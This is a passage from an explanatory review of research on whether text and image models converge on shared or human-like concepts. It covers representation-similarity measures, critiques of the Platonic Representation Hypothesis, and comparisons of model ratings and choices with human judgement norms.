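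In Decay World, the models made 60 numerical predictions and always got the direction of change right, but 23 had the wrong size. Often the model had assumed that energy was the quantity that decayed. For example, if a weight on a spring swings 10 cm to either side and the swing shrinks by 1% per second, it is about 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, as the observations stated. If the energy shrank by 1% per second instead, the swing would still be about 6.1 cm, because in ordinary physics the energy is proportional to the square of the swing.

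Energy is a useful concept in our world, but here it misled the models. People who grew up with Newtonian physics might make the same mistake, but Zhang tested only models. All three models now have successors, and five attempts each are too few to rank them. The results show only that these models sometimes used familiar laws where they didn't apply, not that today's leading systems find it hard to discover new laws.

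### Learning physics from pixels

In the spring experiment, Qwen was given positions that someone had already measured and written down as numbers. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that had to find positions for itself. The researchers included LeCun, who doubts that text is enough for a good world model. The network learned from images of simple simulated worlds and a record of the actions taken in them, with no text and no rewards. It turned each image into a list of 192 numbers and learned to predict the list for the next image.

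In one of these worlds, an agent pushes a block across a flat surface. Linear probes' predictions from the network's internal representations correlated at 0.97 with the agent's position, 0.99 with the block's position and 0.90 with the block's angle. The network did not learn to track these quantities from human vocabulary, so this is better evidence of convergence than a language model's knowledge of the word "angle". But people designed the simulation and decided which quantities to look for.

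Maes and colleagues also changed the recordings partway through and measured the error in the network's predictions of what happened next. In all three worlds they tested, the error rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place. When an object changed colour, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. This network was probably less sensitive to colour because colour doesn't affect how things move in these worlds, whereas a language model has to keep track of colour because people write about it.

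## Whether text models and image models arrive at the same representation

LeWorldModel tracked positions and angles without any text, but its worlds were tiny. A broader test is whether a language model trained only on text and an image model trained only on images represent the same things as similar. Agreement between them would be stronger evidence of convergence than agreement between two language models.

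*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", and predicted that text and image models would agree more as they improved. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects on a wall. In this analogy, text and photographs are two sets of shadows cast by the same objects, and a good enough learner could work out what the objects are from either set.

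Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models to converge on the same representation. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have less room to differ. If a best representation exists, larger networks are more likely to find it. Deep networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, which should keep large ones from fitting the same data in needlessly different ways. These reasons apply most clearly to networks that learn from the same kind of data, so expecting text and image models to converge requires a further argument.

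### One caption for every picture

Suppose the world were a sequence of separate events, each producing exactly one picture and one sentence, with no picture or sentence ever repeated. Each picture would then match exactly one sentence, and each sentence exactly one picture. Mathematicians call this a bijection.

Many networks learn by contrast, which means that they learn to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Huh and colleagues show that for an ideal learner of this kind, the dot product of two vectors is

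f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + constant,

where PMI is the measure of co-occurrence that also arranges the months in a circle. Because pictures and sentences match events one to one, two pictures occur together exactly as often as the two matching sentences do. Their PMIs are therefore equal, and a learner that only sees and a learner that only reads end up with the same table of dot products, up to a constant.

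Huh and colleagues found some support for this in colours. They counted which colours occur near each other in a standard set of small photographs and used the counts to arrange the colours. The result roughly matched both the map of human colour vision and the arrangement in language models.

The argument fails when a sentence fits more than one picture. Suppose lemons appear with tea four times as often as chance predicts, and limes only as often as chance predicts. The PMI with tea is then ln 4, or about 1.39, for lemons and 0 for limes. If the two fruits are equally common and writers call both of them "citrus", that word appears with tea 2.5 times as often as chance predicts, which gives a PMI of 0.92. A reader could not recover the two original PMIs from any amount of such text.

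Huh and colleagues accept that their proof covers only the one-to-one case. They ask how language could convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, or how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". In such cases, they suggest, the mutual information between two models' inputs limits how closely the models can agree. They leave open whether that limit matters in practice.

According to the hypothesis, models converge on the probability distribution over events in the world. Ramidi and Scharp object that a distribution isn't a representation, so a model's representation can't become one. The natural reply is that models converge on some representation of that distribution, possibly the table of PMIs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers haven't agreed on what the end point is.

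### Counting shared neighbours

To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues used the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item, find its k nearest neighbours in each model, count how many the two lists have in common, and divide by k. The score is the average over all items. Here is an invented case with five items and k = 2, with the nearest neighbour listed first:

| Item | Neighbours in the image model | Neighbours in the text model | Shared |
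| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lemon | tennis ball, lime | lime, tennis ball | 2 of 2 |
| Lime | lemon, tennis ball | lemon, tennis ball | 2 of 2 |
| Tennis ball | lemon, lime | hammer, screwdriver | 0 of 2 |
| Hammer | screwdriver, tennis ball | screwdriver, tennis ball | 2 of 2 |
| Screwdriver | hammer, tennis ball | hammer, tennis ball | 2 of 2 |

The score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.8. With k = 1 it falls to 0.6, because the lemon's closest neighbour is the tennis ball in one model and the lime in the other. Both scores look high partly because there are so few items. With n items, two unrelated models would score k / (n − 1) on average, or 0.5 for k = 2 and 0.25 for k = 1 in this example.

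Huh and colleagues gave image models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each picture and its caption, they measured the fraction of the 10 nearest neighbours (k = 10) that the two models shared, which would be about 0.01 by chance. One family of image models, DINOv2, was trained without captions, with one network learning to match another's output on differently altered versions of the same photograph. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the image models, and more detailed captions also raised the score.

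The score still reached only 0.16, so a caption and its picture shared, on average, fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues didn't settle whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference between the models.

### What the shared part responds to

He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, tested which features of pictures and captions produce the agreement between text and image models. They used 1,000 everyday photographs with human-written captions. They fitted a linear formula to predict one model's hidden states from the other's, rather than comparing neighbours, and measured how well the formula predicted held-out items.

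Prediction was poor in the early layers of both kinds of model and best in the middle to late layers. Turning the photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees didn't make prediction worse. Removing the background did make it worse, and removing the objects made it worse still. Scrambling the words of the captions hurt prediction from images to text more than keeping only the nouns did.

This is good evidence that the models share information about what a scene contains, but it limits what their agreement can show about perception. If the agreement persists when all colour is removed, a high score isn't evidence that the text model represents how yellow a lemon is.

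He and colleagues also averaged the hidden states for several captions of the same picture, and prediction from the image model kept improving up to about ten captions. Averaging over several pictures generated from the same caption improved prediction in the other direction. When they shuffled the pairings, averaging didn't help. Each caption mentions some things and omits others, so an average is a little closer to the complete description that the one-to-one argument depends on.

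A linear formula is also a more lenient test than shared neighbours, because it can stretch some dimensions and ignore others. Two models could share few neighbours and still be easy to translate into each other. Since concept convergence means that concepts can be translated, He and colleagues' measure is in one way closer to the theory. But it can't show that the two models would generalise alike. A model that represents lemons as close to tennis balls will tend to extend what it learns about one to the other, and a linear formula could match it to a model that represents them as further apart.

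### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

In the five-item example, the tennis ball is one of the lime's neighbours in both models only because the list contains no fruit besides the lime and the lemon. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that a collection of 1,024 pictures has the same problem. If it contains only a few cars, those few will be a car's neighbours in any two competent models. With many more pictures, the car's neighbours might be cars photographed from the same angle in the image model, but captions that name the same make in the text model.

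The researchers kept the same 1,024 items but searched for each item's nearest neighbours in much larger collections. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score with ten neighbours per item (k = 10) fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Most of the matches remaining in the largest collections were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

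A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, which is below one in a million for 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues reply that this shows only partial agreement, because two models with the same representation would have the same neighbours at every level of detail. When they increased k, the number of neighbours compared, so that it always covered the nearest 1% of items, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. The models agree much more on which items are in a picture's nearest 1% than on which of those items are closest to it.

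Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, proved that when k is fixed, enlarging the collection means that two models are compared at shorter distances, so at least part of the collapse comes from a change of scale. This limits Koepke and colleagues' result but doesn't overturn it, because they enlarged the collection in order to test finer detail. In Shi and colleagues' measurements, the size of the fall also depended on the type of model. Each doubling of the number of pictures lowered the score by about a third for text–image pairs, by about 14% for pairs of image models, and by less than 1% for language models that differed only in their random starting point.

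The upward trend has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 55 language models, including recent ones. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than the newer models' average would have (R² between −1.75 and −0.58). Better reasoning no longer went with closer agreement. On two measures closer to text prediction, the old trend partly continued, with R² of 0.30 and 0.49. The experiment used older image models, which might have held the scores down, but all four sizes of DINOv2 gave the same result.

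Koepke and colleagues also tested the one-to-one assumption, using a dataset with 11 generated captions for each picture and another with 12 generated pictures for each caption. The score fell as they added more captions or pictures. They attribute this mainly to a fault in the measure. If a picture has 11 near-duplicates made from the same caption, those fill its list of neighbours, while the caption's neighbours must be captions of something else.

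### Coarse agreement and fine agreement

To separate broad categories from detail, Koepke and colleagues turned to ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and compared two measures. One was RSA, which correlates the ranks of all pairwise distances. The other was centred kernel alignment (CKA). To compute its linear version, subtract each model's average vector and make a table K of the dot products between all items. CKA is the cosine between the two models' tables:

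CKA = Σ K_A K_B / √(Σ K_A² · Σ K_B²),

where each sum runs over every entry in the table. Large dot products count most, so CKA mainly reflects the few strongest dimensions. Here are four items in two imaginary models:

| Item | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lemon | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Lime | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Hammer | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| Saw | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) |

The first number separates fruit from tools and is the same in both models. The second records a finer difference, and its values in the two models are uncorrelated across the four items. CKA is 1,296 / 1,312, or about 0.99, but RSA is only 0.5 because the lemon is closer to the hammer in one model and to the saw in the other.

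The real models showed a similar gap. Koepke and colleagues compared the agreement between text and image models with the agreement between image models, which they treat as a ceiling:

| Measure | Text–image agreement as a share of the ceiling |
| --- | --- |
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA, all pictures | 51–58% |
| RSA, pictures within one class | 77–85% |
| RSA, averages of whole classes | at most 84% |

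They conclude that text and image models share a coarse layout but organise the detail differently. The first two rows fit this well, but the third doesn't fit a simple version of it, because the models come closer to the ceiling on pictures within one class than on all pictures together. With 1,000 classes, nearly every pair of pictures comes from two different classes, so the overall RSA mostly depends on comparisons such as whether a particular lemon is further from a particular hammer or a particular dog. The models seem to agree fairly well on how categories relate on average, and on the order within a category, but less well on how an individual picture relates to everything outside its category. These percentages also depend on how well the image models agree with each other, because a low ceiling is easier to approach.

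Missing information could explain the gap, since a short caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write captions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose with caption length at first, but stopped improving at 100 to 250 words and stayed well below the ceiling. They infer that the two kinds of model arrange the same information differently.

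This inference is plausible but uncertain, because a caption can get longer without adding what was missing. Gemini might describe a lemon for three paragraphs and never specify the angle of its stem. The researchers themselves propose a stricter test, in which one system describes a picture in words and another rebuilds it from the description. If the rebuilt picture matched the original, the description would have left nothing out.

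### Whether the trend survives a correction for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons larger models can appear to agree more that are unrelated to what they have learned. First, CKA scores between unrelated models rise with the number of dimensions in their hidden states. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so a high score is more likely for deeper models because there are more pairs of layers to compare.

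Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the pairings, so that each caption went with a random picture, and repeating the whole analysis 200 times or so. If τ is the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the score is below τ. Suppose two models have a CKA of 0.40 and τ is 0.25. The calibrated score is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20.

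This correction reduced the correlation between the language model's ability and its CKA with image models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

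Koepke and colleagues interpret the same result differently. Gröger and colleagues also used 1,024 items and k = 10, so their "local" neighbourhoods covered about 1% of the collection. At that size, sharing neighbours mostly means agreeing on broad categories. On this reading, the local agreement that survived the correction and the global agreement that disappeared are two measurements of the same coarse overlap. The results from larger collections favour this reading.

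In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because the neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To test global structure without comparing exact distances, You, Jang and colleagues linked all the items in each model into one network with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap survived the correction and generally grew as models became more capable. It weakened when the shared links also had to have similar lengths.

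However, such a network always links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of the links that text and image models share, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1. The remaining links also overlapped more than chance predicts, but there was no established trend in this overlap as models grew.

Shi and colleagues explain much of the dispute by arranging the tests in a lattice, ordered by strength. Two models that agree on all distances must also agree on the order of the distances, which means they must agree on every item's neighbours. Neither implication holds in reverse. Huh and colleagues based their claim about the strongest kind of agreement mainly on evidence from one of the weakest tests.

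Shi and colleagues also reopened the question of global convergence. They showed that the correction can remove a trend when researchers apply it to the best-matching layers, because the chance level of CKA follows whichever layer spreads its items over the most dimensions. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, though this result comes from only three model sizes. When they chose the middle or last layer in advance, the correction didn't reverse the trend in any of four families.

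Their most worrying result is that omitting a routine preprocessing step can reverse the relationship between a language model's size and its similarity to image models. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values in the hidden states and then scaled every vector to the same length. At the middle layer of BLOOMZ models, the correlation between model size and the number of neighbours shared with image models was 0.84 with this procedure and −0.92 with scaling alone. A trend this sensitive to preprocessing is weak evidence that models approach a single representation as they grow.

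The remaining difference between the two models is mostly in which things are closer together. Shi and colleagues fitted a straight line between the models' squared distances, then allowed any curve that keeps them in order. If the models ordered all distances the same way and differed only in how they stretched them, the curve would have accounted for the remaining difference, but it explained almost nothing more than the line.

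### Convergence towards language, or only on the input

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* that models converge on the structure of language. If so, even a learner trained without text would tend towards the categories that people have words for, which would strongly support the idea that human concepts are natural ones.

The evidence comes from a measure that depends on which model it starts from. It takes an item's neighbours in the language model, finds those neighbours' own neighbours in the image model, and checks whether the original item is among them. Across 22 image models and 29 language models, it was among them 57.7% of the time. When the measure started from the image model instead, the rate was 56.6%. Starting from the language model gave the higher rate in 83% of the model pairs.

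A consistent gap of one percentage point doesn't necessarily mean that image models are converging towards language. If they were, they should get closer to it as they improve, but the gap showed no trend with model size. Zhang and colleagues also found, using artificial data, that a difference in how tightly the items cluster is enough to produce such a gap. Language models' vectors are among the most tightly clustered, so this difference could explain the result without any convergence towards language.

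*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) proposes that models process their input in similar ways but differ in what they do with it. The study compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems and split each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on those that most of them solved (0.830), although mathematics problems showed the opposite pattern.

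Usama and Chang then compared untrained networks with random weights and found an average CKA of 0.864, against 0.612 for trained ones, so training made the networks less alike on this measure. Two untrained networks of similar design process the same sentence in similar ways. Shuffling the pairings doesn't correct for this, because it removes the similarity that comes from the shared input and design.

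These experiments included no image models. An untrained image model and an untrained language model receive different inputs, so their baseline similarity should be much lower and can't simply explain away the agreement between captions and pictures. But the results do undermine high CKA between language models as evidence that they have learned the same concepts. The split by layer only partly fits the results of He and colleagues, who found the best match between text and images in the middle to late layers, not at the start.

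### Two models and a person

The coarse agreement between language models and DINOv2 is some of the best evidence so far for convergence over inheritance, but it doesn't show that either kind of model has human concepts. For example, if photographers often take pictures of lemons in Sicily and writers often mention Sicily when they write about lemons, both kinds of model might represent lemons as similar to Mediterranean harbours. People who sort fruit by taste or use would not.

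People also took the photographs used in the tests and matched them with captions. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that behave like humans, which could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't resolve the disjunction problem, an old puzzle about reference in the philosophy of mind. If an internal state responds to both lemons and convincing wax lemons, it might represent lemons and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "lemon or wax lemon". Two models with that state would agree perfectly under either description. A person can discover that she mistook a wax lemon for a real one by biting into it.

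Comparing models with brains tests more directly whether models and people share a representation. Huh and colleagues mention such comparisons only briefly, as further support for their hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats them as a separate test. If brains share the representation that models are approaching, whatever moves models towards it should also make their hidden states match recordings of brain activity more closely. That prediction could fail even if text and image models agreed completely with each other.

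He and colleagues instead used 1,000 cases in which people had chosen between two generated pictures for the same prompt. In every pair of models they tested, the hidden states for the prompts matched those for the preferred pictures better than those for the rejected ones. Neither model in a pair had learned from the other's kind of data, so the models shared something with the people beyond recognising the subject. But people may prefer a picture because it is sharper or better composed, and a clearer picture is also easier for an image model to process. A preference between two pictures of a lemon also doesn't show whether the person would place the lemon closer to a lime or to a grapefruit.

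## Text-trained models compared with human ratings and judgements

A language model could match an image model on which things are alike and still differ from people. To compare models with people directly, researchers use norms, which are large published tables of people's judgements about words.

For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words on nine scales, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is, how exciting it is and how easy it is to picture. The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms contain ratings of about 40,000 words, on a scale from 0 to 5, for six senses and for movements of five parts of the body. These are the ratings that Gupta and colleagues tried to predict from word vectors.

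In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four language models for the same ratings. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro had also learned from images. The researchers used all eleven Lancaster scales and seven Glasgow scales. They call the seven Glasgow scales non-sensorimotor because none of them concerns a particular sense or movement. The Lancaster comparison covered the 4,442 words that appear in both the Lancaster and Glasgow norms.

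People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers used agreement between people as a benchmark. On each scale, they correlated the ratings of pairs of people, then correlated the ratings from each run of a model with those of each person. They counted a model as matching people if its correlations with them weren't significantly lower than their correlations with one another.

Agreement between people is a fairly easy benchmark for a model to reach, because the model can exceed it by predicting average ratings. Suppose each person's ratings correlate at 0.8 with the average person's, and people's individual quirks are unrelated. Two people's ratings will then correlate at only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but a model that gave each item its average rating would correlate with each person at 0.8. On the scale for good and bad, all four models agreed with individuals more closely than individuals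 agreed with one another.

The researchers also used RSA to compare each model with each person, computing the distances between words from their ratings within each group of scales. The last two columns give the average for each company's two models, lower score first:

| Kind of scale | Comparisons in which the model matched people | RSA, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | RSA, PaLM and Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
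| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 | 0.36 and 0.45 | 0.27 and 0.35 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 0.33 and 0.45 | 0.01 and 0.14 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 0.13 and 0.25 | 0.03 and 0.14 |

GPT-4 produced all six matches on the sensory and motor scales. The drop from non-sensorimotor to sensory scales is large in the first column, but it almost disappears in RSA for the two GPT models. One likely reason is that distances depend most on the scales where ratings vary most. Most English words score close to zero for taste and smell, so a model can get those two scales wrong without changing the distances much. The weakness on motor scales appears in every column.

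Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest two explanations for it. People may write less about movements than about sights and sounds, or concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. The first would be another case like the tight jar lid, but the ratings aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Whether images explain GPT-4's better ratings

Unlike GPT-3.5, GPT-4 was trained on images, so the researchers checked whether GPT-4's advantage was largest on the most visual scales. They measured how visual a scale is by correlating people's ratings on it with their ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a word is to picture and 0.01 for taste.

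For each scale, they then compared the two models' correlations with people. They first converted each correlation r with

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

which stretches the top of the range, where improvement is harder. On concreteness, GPT-3.5 scored 0.71 and GPT-4 scored 0.93, a gain of 0.77 in z. On the scale for good and bad, the scores were 0.90 and 0.93, a gain of only 0.19. Across the 18 scales, how visual a scale is accounted for 70% of the variation in these gains (R² = 0.70). For Gemini's gains over PaLM, R² was 0.26.

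As in Marjieh and colleagues' study, this doesn't isolate the effect of images, because GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in its size, training text and post-training. Xu, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the companies have published too little to separate these factors. Some of their results are also evidence against images as the cause. In the comparison with individual people, GPT-3.5's shortfall on taste was 2.79 standard deviations, one of its worst, while GPT-4's was 0.05, and photographs are unlikely to have produced that improvement. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model with no image input, performed about as well as GPT-4.

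An explanation based on general improvement would still have to account for the larger gains on visual scales. Newer results suggest that size alone can produce a similar pattern.

### Newer models rate the senses well

All four models in that study date from 2023. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave a similar task to 21 more recent ones. The models rated 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion". Five of the statements were about senses and one was about the rater's own movement. These are some of the correlations with people's average ratings:

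| Model | All 14 scales | Five sensory scales | Own movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | −0.16 | 0.53 |

Ratings from two separate groups of people would correlate at about 0.87 across all the scales, so the best models are fairly close to the limit. The models' sensory ratings are now among their best, reversing the 2023 pattern.

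The two Llama models are the most useful comparison for the question about images because neither takes image input. The larger model is far better than the smaller one on sensory scales, but the two differ much less on scales for emotion, morality and social life. Greater size can therefore improve sensory ratings more than other ratings without any images, and GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. Measuring what images add requires pairs of models that are matched except for image training.

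The models are still weakest on movement, and larger ones aren't reliably better at it. But this evidence is more limited than the Lancaster comparison because it comes from one statement, which a model may interpret differently from people. A difference in interpretation seems more likely than Gemini 3.1 Pro knowing less about movement than an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

Good average scores can also hide stable differences between models. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, collected 74.9 million ratings from ten open models for more than 100,000 words on 14 norms, including five of the Lancaster senses. Averaged over the norms, the models' correlations with people ranged from 0.48 to 0.67. The researchers divided each rating into five parts:

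rating = overall average + word + model + model's own view of that word + noise.

If one model rates everything a point too high, the difference counts toward the "model" part of the variation. If it rates "lemon" unusually high for touch, compared with both its own usual ratings and the other models' ratings of "lemon", the difference counts toward a part specific to that model and word. These specific differences accounted for 16.9% of all the variation on average, and 14.3% on the sensory scales. Variation shared by all ten models accounted for 32.1%.

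The differences between models weren't random. A model's deviations on one norm were 1.7 to 3.4 times as predictable from its own deviations on the other norms as from another model's. If text fully determined the fine structure of concepts, large models trained on much of the same text should differ only by noise. But all ten models had also been trained to follow instructions, and this post-training might explain the differences.

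### What a rating reports

When Xu, Peng and colleagues first gave the models the Lancaster instructions, the models replied that they had no body and couldn't experience anything. So the researchers changed the question from how strongly "you" experience a concept to how strongly "human beings" do. They argue that the answers are still valid because the models have to use their own internal representations to produce them.

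A person rating "lemon" for taste consults her own experience, whereas a model predicts how people would rate it. Someone who has never skied can correctly predict that most people connect "slalom" with their legs. A high score therefore shows that a model can identify which concepts involve which senses, but not that it has those concepts in the form people have them. The norms were also public before developers trained these models, so the training data may include some of the ratings.

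A fine-tuning experiment shows that low scores are ambiguous as well. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its distances between words on the eleven Lancaster scales correlated with people's at only 0.19. Its ratings for sight correlated with people's at −0.08, even though the model is multimodal. The researchers then trained it on people's ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. The correlation between distances rose to 0.72.

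A model can't learn from ratings of 2,358 words how strongly people associate 1,572 other words with touch. Most of that information must already have been in the model, and the training taught it to express that information as ratings. Some of the gap other studies found may likewise come from how models answer.

The improvement carried over to some tests but not others. Training on Dutch ratings raised the score on English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the score for movement rose from 0.11 to 0.35, perhaps because people also feel the things they handle. The model gained least on taste and smell. People gave most words nearly the same low rating on those scales, so the model had little to learn from.

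Training on 800 multiple-choice questions about sensory knowledge improved the model's ratings much less than training on ratings did. The correlation for touch rose from 0.32 to 0.53, compared with 0.83 after training on English ratings. On five of the eleven scales, including hearing and smell, the model did not improve. The questions covered both senses, so if they had improved the model's concepts of sounds and smells, its ratings should have improved too. Wu, Conde and colleagues describe the effect of training on ratings as a reorganisation of the model's representations, but they measured only its answers, so the model might have learned mainly how to do the rating task.

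### Picking the odd one out

Researchers can avoid these problems by asking people for a choice instead of a number. In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) points out that this works even if people would use a rating scale differently from one another or can't say how similar two things seem.

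The third object also changes what counts as similar. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, because both are food, but they might not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

Researchers can summarise millions of such choices by giving each object a short list of non-negative numbers and predicting that people will pair the two objects with the largest dot product. Suppose the first number stands for food and the second for drink, with tomato at (2, 0), milk at (2, 2), wine at (1, 3) and table at (0, 0). Tomato and milk have a dot product of 4, and each has a dot product of 0 with table, so table is the odd one out. If wine replaces table, milk and wine have the largest dot product, 8, so tomato is the odd one out. In practice, a computer finds the lists that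 best predict the choices, and researchers then name each dimension, or position in the list, by looking at which objects score highest on it.

For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects from models. According to Ramidi and Scharp, the models were ChatGPT-3.5, which worked from text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which could also take images. Each model's choices produced 66 dimensions, most of them easy to interpret, such as "animal-related". The objects also formed clusters much like those in human data. Xinhua (2025) reports that multimodal models' choices were more consistent with people's.

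The 66 dimensions found in each case may not be the same. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the human ones. Some are categories that text covers well, such as food, plants and weapons. Others are more purely visual, including white, red, black, orange, round, tubular and grainy. A model can agree with most human choices using only the category dimensions, because three objects picked at random from 1,854 will often include one from an obviously different category.

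ChatGPT had also been through post-training, in which people's judgements shaped its answers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, avoided this by using LLaMA3-70B before post-training, when it had learned only to predict text. They also read its hidden states instead of asking it to choose. The prompt contained a few pairs of descriptions and words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite". They treated the hidden state just before the model produced "moon" as the model's representation of the concept.

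With 24 example pairs, the model produced exactly the right word 89% of the time. The researchers then used the hidden states to predict several kinds of human judgement:

| Human judgement | Word vectors | LLaMA3-70B | Limit set by people's own agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odd one out of three objects | 43.5% | 52.4% | 67.7% |
| Category of an object | 77.9% | 90.6% | not given |

Random guessing would pick the odd one out a third of the time. LLaMA's accuracy is therefore a little more than half of the way from chance to the limit, and the accuracy of word vectors is about 30% of the way. The model also did well on scales within a category, such as the speed of animals. Its median correlation with people was 0.82 across 52 combinations of a category and a property. This is better evidence of agreement on fine distinctions than the category scores, because knowing that something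 is an animal doesn't help rank it among animals.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that human-like concepts can emerge from language prediction alone. On the odd-one-out task, though, the model did worst when people's choices relied mainly on colour or texture. This may be partly because people saw a photograph of a particular object, while the model had only a general description, which would not include details such as the colour of the mug in the photograph. But brain scans showed a similar gap. The model's representations predicted activity across much of the visual cortex while people looked at the objects, but a representation built from human choices explained more of the activity in the areas that process an image first.

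None of these comparisons show whether models arrived at human-like concepts independently or picked them up from human writing. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* found that better models organise concepts more like knowledge bases such as Wikidata, which are large collections of facts recorded by people. A model that learned its categories from human writing should show the same resemblance, because people also wrote the knowledge bases.

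### Listing what comes to mind

Ratings and odd-one-out tasks both specify what to compare, but people ordinarily use concepts without being told which aspects matter. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore also asked their 21 models to list properties freely. Each model gave four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and the researchers repeated this ten times.

They sorted the answers into four groups. For "sympathy", the instructions gave "hug" as an example of something people sense or do, "friends" as social, "joy" as an internal state and "sun" as a verbal association. The table compares the shares of two groups. The last column shows whether a model gave each kind of property for the same words as people did:

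| | Internal states and emotions | Verbal associations | Average correlation with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 between two groups |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The models mentioned feelings less than half as often as people did and relied much more on related words. The best of the 21 models, Llama 3.1 70B, had a correlation of only 0.38, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The models' answers resembled one another more than they resembled people's.

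The gap remained in several checks. The human data came from a study of German words, but a second comparison, which used English data and sorted the answers differently, gave a best score of 0.37 against a limit of 0.92. Asking for twelve properties raised Claude's score only to 0.35. Asking the models to recall their own experiences lowered the scores of all three models in the table. A language model did most of the sorting, but hand-sorting a sample barely changed the results. The limit of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because it doesn't allow for disagreement between the people who sorted the human answers and whoever sorted the models'.

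A lack of sensory experience doesn't explain the pattern well. In the second comparison, every model did better on concrete words, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.53, than on abstract ones. Chlapanis and colleagues take this as a sign that the gap is specific to abstract concepts, although 0.53 is also far below what people reach. The models also listed things people sense or do about as often as people did. Their lists lacked feelings, even though novels and letters are full of them.

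Post-training may account for part of this, because developers train models to be informative, not to say what they feel. Two small models were closer to people before post-training. Qwen3 8B scored 0.45 before and 0.36 after, and Gemma 3 4B scored 0.41 before and 0.37 after. But the versions without post-training needed extra examples in the prompt, which can influence the answers, and they still overused verbal associations.

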